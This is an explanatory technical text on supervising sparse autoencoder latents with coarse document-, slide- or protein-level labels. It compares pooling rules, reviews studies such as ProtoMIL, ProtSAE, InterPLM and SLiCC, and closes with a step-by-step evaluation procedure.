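For a document of four words with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.854. The last two columns of the table show how fast the document's score rises with one word's score, which determines how strongly training acts on that word.

| Rule | Document score | Effect of each 0.1 word | Effect of the 0.8 word |
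|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.854 | 0.162 | 0.729 |

Suppose a document has the label, and a latent gives one of its four words a probability of 0.8 and the other three 0.1. Training on the mean pushes all four probabilities up equally, even for words like "the". Training on the maximum pushes up only the highest one. Training on noisy-OR pushes up all four, but gives the 0.8 word 4.5 times as much weight as each of the others.

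If the document doesn't have the label, the noisy-OR loss is −log(1 − P) = −Σ log(1 − pᵢ), the same as the loss from labelling every word negative, as the multiple-instance assumption requires. Using the maximum instead lowers only one word's probability at a time, so training on the same document is slower.

Each pooling rule fails differently. With the mean, a perfect latent that is active on one word in 100 gives a document score of only 0.01, and a latent can score close to 1 only if it is active on nearly every word. Mean pooling therefore tends to produce a latent that detects the kind of document rather than the concept.

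Taking the maximum makes the result depend on chance early in training. If "patient" starts with a slightly higher score than "nausea", training raises the score for "patient" and may never get to "nausea".

Noisy-OR scores rise with document length. If every word scores 0.01, a document of a hundred words scores 0.63, and one of a thousand words scores more than 0.999. A long report can therefore match a positive label even if no word in it clearly has the concept. Starting with very low word scores helps, and so does taking the maximum within each sentence before combining sentences.

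A compromise is to pool only the K highest scores. With K = 2, their mean in the example is 0.45. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, used a similar method on microscope slides, but without a sparse autoencoder. They used a vision-language model to score named concepts on small patches of each slide, then predicted the diagnosis from a linear combination of the concepts on the top K patches.

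### Learning the topic instead of the concept

Pooling determines which words a latent is trained on, but it can't guarantee that they are the right ones. If every report with a side effect contains both "patient" and "nausea", and no other report contains either word, a latent for "patient" and a latent for "nausea" have the same maximum on every document, and therefore the same loss.

Language models make this problem worse, because the activation vector at each word also contains information about earlier words. A latent can therefore detect the topic of a report at almost any later word, or even at a full stop. So if a latent is active on only a few words, that is not evidence that those words express the concept.

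The best remedy is to include negative documents on the same topic, in this case reports about the same drugs and the same kinds of patient but without side effects. "Patient" then no longer predicts the label.

After training, one can also test the latent by deleting the sentence that mentions the side effect and running the rest of the report through the model again. If the latent's highest activation barely changes, the latent has probably learned the topic.

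### Slide labels in pathology

In pathology, digital tissue slides are so large that researchers cut them into thousands of patches, but the label often applies only to the whole slide. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) combines slide labels with a sparse autoencoder in a system called ProtoMIL.

They first trained the autoencoder without labels, on embeddings of single patches from CONCH, an image model for pathology. The slide labels came in only afterwards, to train a pooling step and a linear classifier. For each slide, the score for class c is

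Σᵢ Σₚ w_ci aₚ hₚᵢ + b_c

Here hₚᵢ is the activation of latent i on patch p, w_ci is the weight of that latent for class c, and b_c is a constant. The *attention weights* aₚ are learned and sum to 1 over the slide. Equal weights give mean pooling, and putting all the weight on one patch is close to maximum pooling, so training can produce something in between.

The score is a sum over latents, so each latent's contribution is easy to calculate. For example, three patches might have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A latent with activations of 2, 0 and 5 on those patches and a class weight of 0.5 then contributes 0.5 × (1.4 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.95.

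Only 74 of the 2,048 latents were ever active on about 7.7 million training patches, so it was practical to examine all 74. A pathologist judged that 75% of the latents found on a metastatic breast cancer dataset and 86% of those found on a prostate cancer dataset captured a single pathology feature.

But on the prostate slides, three of the ten latents that contributed most to the classification had no diagnostic meaning. They responded to out-of-focus areas and the borders of the tissue. The researchers set these and other artefact latents to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance hardly changed:

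| | Breast, accuracy | Breast, AUC | Prostate, accuracy | Prostate, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.970 |
| Artefact latents removed | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.964 |

The classifier didn't need the artefacts, since its accuracy on whole slides was almost the same with the wrong latents as without them. This makes slide labels a poor guide for choosing or naming latents. People noticed the problem only when they looked at the patches.

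ProtoMIL also avoids part of the danger by training the autoencoder without labels. Using slide labels to select a latent can still lead to a bad choice, but it can't turn a good latent into a detector for blurred tissue. This design is fairly safe for someone with many coarse labels and few fine ones, though it has the usual disadvantage that there may be no latent for the concept.

The same design works for text. The simplest version takes each latent's maximum activation over all tokens and trains a classifier on these maxima. As the last section described, Kantamneni and colleagues found that this made latents considerably more competitive with probes than using only the last token did.

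### Protein labels for single amino acids

Slide labels in ProtoMIL never change the latents, but in *ProtSAE* (2025), Liu, Lei and colleagues used coarse labels to train the latents. They worked with ESM2-15B, a language model whose input is a protein's amino acid sequence instead of text. The labels were Gene Ontology terms, most of which apply to a whole protein.

Like AlignSAE, the method reserves one latent for each term and leaves the others free. It differs in that the labels set the direction of each reserved latent's encoder vector, and the reconstruction loss can change only the vector's length. A separate predictor learns from the labels to detect each term, using its own binary classification loss, and the encoder vector must point in the same direction as the predictor's weights. Letting the reconstruction loss change the direction too improved reconstruction slightly but made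 prediction much worse.

The autoencoder tended to reconstruct its input with the free latents rather than the reserved ones. The researchers therefore required each reserved latent's activation to be at least the average activation of the free latents whenever the predictor gives its term a probability above 0.5.

These are the average results for predicting protein function from three groups of terms. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more sensitive than AUC to mistakes on rare terms.

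| Method | AUC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.565 | 0.379 |
| Linear probe | 0.751 | 0.522 |
| ProtSAE | 0.797 | 0.487 |

ProtSAE did much better than an ordinary autoencoder and about as well as a probe. But these scores are for whole proteins, so they don't test whether the latents are active in the right places.

An appendix to *ProtSAE* describes scoring each amino acid against each function. If every amino acid inherits its protein's label, training treats all of them as positive examples, and a latent can do well by recognising the protein's family from any position.

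The published examples don't settle whether a latent can locate a feature more precisely than its labels do. The latent for "iron ion binding" was strongly active on a receptor structure that recognises and transports iron, a larger region than the iron-binding site. Other latents did highlight the binding sites for zinc and manganese, but their labels came from a separate dataset of binding sites, so their supervision was probably finer.

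### Scoring latents against large regions

Coarse labels also cause problems when the latents are already trained and only need to be matched to concepts. A label may cover a whole region of a protein while the latent marks one important position in it, so even a good latent gets very low ordinary recall.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found a clear example in ESM-2, a smaller model from the same family. They compared latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-annotated proteins. One latent was active on two amino acids in each *tyrosine recombinase domain*, a region of some proteins that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was active nowhere else in the test data, so its precision was 1. But it missed nearly all of the amino acids in each domain, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 was about 0.02.

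They still counted precision by amino acid, but counted recall by domain:

recall = domains with at least one correct active amino acid / all domains

The latent was active in all 45 domains, so its recall rose to 1, and so did its F1.

This is maximum pooling applied to scoring. It makes sense for testing whether a protein contains the domain, but not for testing where the domain begins and ends. A latent that marks two positions and one that marks the entire domain both get a recall of 1. The first might be better named "conserved position in a tyrosine recombinase", so both kinds of recall are worth reporting.

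Counting recall by domain also makes high recall more likely by chance. A latent that is active on a random 1% of amino acids would be active at least once in 84% of domains that are 180 amino acids long. Low precision usually keeps such a latent from counting as a match. If the domains cover 2% of all amino acids, precision is 0.02 and F1 is about 0.04. But if a concept covers half of all amino acids, the same latent has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.63, above the cutoff of 0.5 that Simon and Zou used for a match.

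Their controls suggest that this was not a serious problem. They chose the latents on 25,000 proteins and checked them on another 25,000. They also trained autoencoders on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, and none of those latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single types of amino acid. Computing a chance level with shuffled activations would still be sensible for long, common concepts.

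Some apparent errors turned out to be missing labels. One latent marked a position in a short pattern called a Nudix box. It was highly active on a protein without that annotation, but another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein had a Nudix box. Missing labels are even more harmful in training, because noisy-OR treats every amino acid in an unlabelled protein as a negative example and penalizes the highest scores most, though these are the most likely to be right.

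### What a parent label leaves open

For the earlier photographs labelled "dog", we want one latent for corgis and another for poodles, so we reserve two latents and train their sum to be 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else. The table shows two pairs of latents that each meet this target exactly.

| Photograph | Corgi latent | Poodle latent | Indoor-dog latent | Outdoor-dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
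| Corgi indoors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corgi outdoors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle indoors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poodle outdoors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supervised loss depends only on the sum, which is the same for both pairs on every photograph, so the two pairs have the same loss. Adding any number of photographs with the same labels wouldn't change that, and neither would replacing the sum with the maximum or noisy-OR. Even an arbitrary division of the dogs into two groups would have the same loss.

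Something other than the parent label has to decide. There are four main candidates.

**Reconstruction** favours whichever division explains more of the activation vector. Suppose the vector for each dog photograph is the sum of a common "dog" vector, a component of length 2 for the breed, and a perpendicular component of length 1 for the scene. The breed component points in opposite directions for corgis and poodles, as does the scene component for indoors and outdoors. If only one latent is active per photograph, with an activation of 1, breed latents have a squared error of 1 because they leave out the scene. Scene latents leave out the breed and have a squared error of 4, so reconstruction favours breed latents.

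If the two lengths were swapped, it would favour scenes. But if latents outside the group already represent "indoors" and "outdoors" for all photographs, the dog group no longer needs to represent the scene, and only breed is left to explain. Labelling the scenes can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who only cares about dogs.

A sparsity limit on the number of active latents rules out solutions where both latents are half active on every dog. It doesn't determine whether the latents separate dogs by breed or by scene, because either split activates one latent per photograph.

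**Exclusivity** means that two latents in a group can't be active together. It rules out grouping "brown dog" with "small dog", since many dogs are both. But a photograph is normally either indoors or outdoors, so exclusivity doesn't rule out grouping the scene latents.

**A few fine labels** are the most direct solution. If we know the breeds of ten dogs, and each is equally likely to be a corgi or a poodle whatever the scene, latents that divide the dogs by scene would match all ten labels by luck only about once in 500 tries, even if we can choose which latent to call "corgi". Comparing many possible divisions requires more labels. The labelled examples also have to be varied, since ten corgis indoors and ten poodles outdoors would not show whether the latents divide by breed or by scene. We can also add the same labels to the training loss. Sparse Concept Anchoring showed on colours that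 labelling a very small share of the data can be enough to fix a direction.

### SLiCC: a group of atoms for each label

Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, rely mainly on reconstruction. They give each labelled concept a group of atoms and let training decide what goes in the group. An image embedding x is approximated as

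x ≈ Σⱼ Bⱼαⱼ

where Bⱼ contains the atoms for concept j and αⱼ contains their activations, none of which can be negative. The possible sums within a group form a cone, which explains the name. If an image doesn't have the label j, all of αⱼ must be zero.

One version of the method alternates between finding the best activations for fixed atoms and improving the atoms one at a time. Another trains an autoencoder, with the loss

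1 − cos( x, D(E(x) ⊙ y) )

E is the encoder and D is the decoder. Multiplying by the labels y switches off the groups for concepts that the image doesn't have.

SLiCC's loss never penalises the "animal" group for being active on a photograph without an animal, because the label keeps that activity from reaching the decoder. The groups are therefore not trained as detectors. Adding a yes-or-no loss like G-SAE's would make sense for monitoring.

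#### Testing the finer distinctions

The researchers trained SLiCC on general labels such as "animal", then tested whether the groups preserved finer distinctions such as "dog". For a query image containing a dog, they kept only its "animal" component and looked for the most similar images. The general test counted any image with an animal as correct, while the fine test counted only images with dogs.

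The table shows the mean average precision of the top 20 images, where 1 is perfect, for the largest of three CLIP models. Each cell gives the general score, then the fine score. PASCAL VOC, like COCO, is a collection of everyday photographs. Each CIFAR-100 image consists of two or three small pictures placed at random on a black background.

| Method | COCO | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
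| Whole embedding | 0.794 / 0.694 | 0.851 / 0.784 | 0.601 / 0.450 |
| Separate groups | 0.849 / 0.294 | 0.953 / 0.328 | 0.797 / 0.275 |
| SLiCC, dictionary | 0.950 / 0.785 | 0.967 / 0.863 | 0.909 / 0.658 |
| SLiCC, autoencoder | 0.975 / 0.810 | 0.987 / 0.885 | 0.950 / 0.758 |
| SLiCC autoencoder, negative activations allowed | 0.936 / 0.664 | 0.970 / 0.692 | 0.893 / 0.620 |

"Separate groups", SLiCC's starting point, builds each label's group from the images with that label and ignores the other labels. It best illustrates the problem with parent labels. On PASCAL VOC it scored 0.953 on the general labels, almost as high as SLiCC, but only 0.328 on the fine ones, far below the original embedding. Testing it only on the labels used in training would have missed the poor result on fine labels.

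SLiCC improved both scores on all three datasets, so reconstruction preserved a lot of detail that the labels didn't cover. When activations were allowed to be negative, the fine scores on the two photograph collections fell below those of the whole embedding.

One reason to be careful about the fine scores is that Li and colleagues chose the number of atoms per group, between 5 and 20, by testing fine-label retrieval on a validation set. Training used only general labels, but the method as a whole therefore used some fine ones. Too few atoms merged different kinds of animal, and too many left redundant atoms in the group.

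Some of the detail may also come from the surroundings instead of the animal. The dictionary results above project the query onto one group alone, so the "animal" component can include things that other concepts would explain. Dividing the query among all its labelled concepts at once lowered the fine score on COCO from 0.785 to 0.739 but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 0.658 to 0.721. All four image models showed the same pattern. This is probably because different animals in COCO appear in different surroundings, which help identify the kind of animal, while the combinations in CIFAR-100 are random, so the surroundings don't help.

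More importantly for matching, good retrieval doesn't show that any single atom represents "dog". A group of ten atoms can distinguish dogs from cats through their combined activity, even if each atom responds to a mixture of concepts. To name the atoms, we would still have to compare each one's activations with fine labels.

When the images are unlabelled, CLIP can supply the general labels by comparing each image with the concept names. On COCO, this version still raised the general score, to about 0.89, but its fine score was no better than the whole embedding's.

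### Parents with child dictionaries

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built the relation between parent and child into the autoencoder. They used no labels, but the structure suits labels that name only the parent.

Each parent latent has its own small dictionary of children. If the parent is inactive, so are all its children. If it is active, exactly one child is chosen, and the reconstruction is

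x̂ = Σⱼ ( zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼcⱼ )

The sum runs over the active parents. Parent j contributes its activation zⱼ times its atom dⱼ, and its child contributes cⱼ, a four- or eight-dimensional vector that the matrix Uⱼ maps back to the full space. A corgi is then represented as "dog" plus what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

The loss also includes a tenth of the reconstruction error from using the parent latents alone. Without that term, a parent might only turn a useful set of children on and off, with no meaning of its own.

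The researchers trained the autoencoder on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder and showed less absorption in the first-letter test. It also used somewhat more similar latents for the same sentence in different languages. The sets of eight most active latents for English and French differed by an average of 8.4 latents, compared with 9.8 for the TopK autoencoder, where 16 would mean no overlap.

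Some of the groups look sensible, such as a parent for question words with children for "what", "where" and "who". But others have links that are not "is a" relations. A parent for marriage had a child for divorce, and a parent for the San Francisco Bay Area had one for Stanford.

The results on images are worse. The fixed tree of 361 parents described earlier used this architecture, and its children had little in common. Grandien and colleagues tested it on image models with far fewer latents, so their results don't contradict the ones on text, but they show that the structure alone isn't enough to produce meaningful children. They suggest fixing the upper levels of a hierarchy and letting the autoencoder discover the lower ones.

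We could train the parent latents on coarse labels such as "dog" and let the reconstruction loss determine the child latents. This should keep the parents from drifting to other meanings, but the children could still separate indoor dogs from outdoor dogs.

Ontology links also don't help find a narrower concept when only the broader one is labeled. For example, knowing that every corgi is a dog doesn't help identify which dogs are corgis. The links are useful when the narrower concepts have their own labels. Liu and colleagues added terms to ProtSAE's loss that represent each concept as a sphere and enforce logical relations between the spheres, including "is a" links, and removing these terms made both prediction and reconstruction worse.

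### Finding sub-concepts after training

An alternative is to train an ordinary autoencoder and look for latents that divide a coarse label. In InterPLM, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept, but at most 143 concepts had a match, so many latents shared concepts.

Simon and Zou grouped latents with similar dictionary atoms and compared where they were active. Three latents in one group responded to kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One was active on the structures just before the part of the binding site where the reaction happens, and the others were active at different places near it. All three would have received the same name if they had been named from the database label alone.

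Another group of three latents shared a label for the barrel-shaped part of a particular kind of receptor. One latent matched the label almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to other barrel-shaped proteins. A shared label can therefore hide latents that are broader than the label as well as narrower ones.

This approach suits cases with no fine labels, because people can examine the groups and decide what they mean. People can also check the groups without labels. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* compares latents with more than 20 sources of annotation and aligns the protein structures where a latent is active to see whether they have the same shape.

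### A procedure for coarse labels

The following steps combine these methods. They assume that someone can label a few hundred words, patches or images in detail.

1. **Write down what a positive label means.** It may mean that the concept appears somewhere in the unit, that it applies to most of the unit, or that the input belongs to a broader category. A Gene Ontology term on a protein can mean either of the first two.

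2. **For larger units, choose the pooling rule.** Noisy-OR suits short documents where a single mention is enough. Long documents need the maximum or the top K scores, and slides with thousands of patches may need learned attention weights. The mean is suitable only for concepts that apply to nearly the whole unit, such as its language.

3. **For broader categories, choose the grouping.** Give each parent label a group of latents, with a loss that keeps the whole group inactive on other inputs. Provide labels or free latents for other things that vary among the examples, such as the scene, so that they don't take over the group.

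4. **Add difficult negatives.** These should share the topic or the surroundings but not the concept.

5. **Label a small set in detail, and keep it out of training.** To estimate precision, take a random sample of inputs on which the latent is active and check each one. To estimate recall, label every word in some of the positive documents, because a sample of active words can't reveal what the latent missed. If 45 of 50 active words are correct, precision is 0.9, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.96. The words should come from different documents.

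6. **Score each latent at the fine level.** Also report the score at the coarse level, since a large gap between the two is a sign that the latent has learned the topic or the wrong division. If the fine labels were used to choose the number of latents or the pooling rule, use a separate part of them for the final score.

7. **If the fine scores are poor, add some fine labels to the training loss and test again on others.** If that isn't possible, keep the group as a single detector for "dog", and don't name its members.
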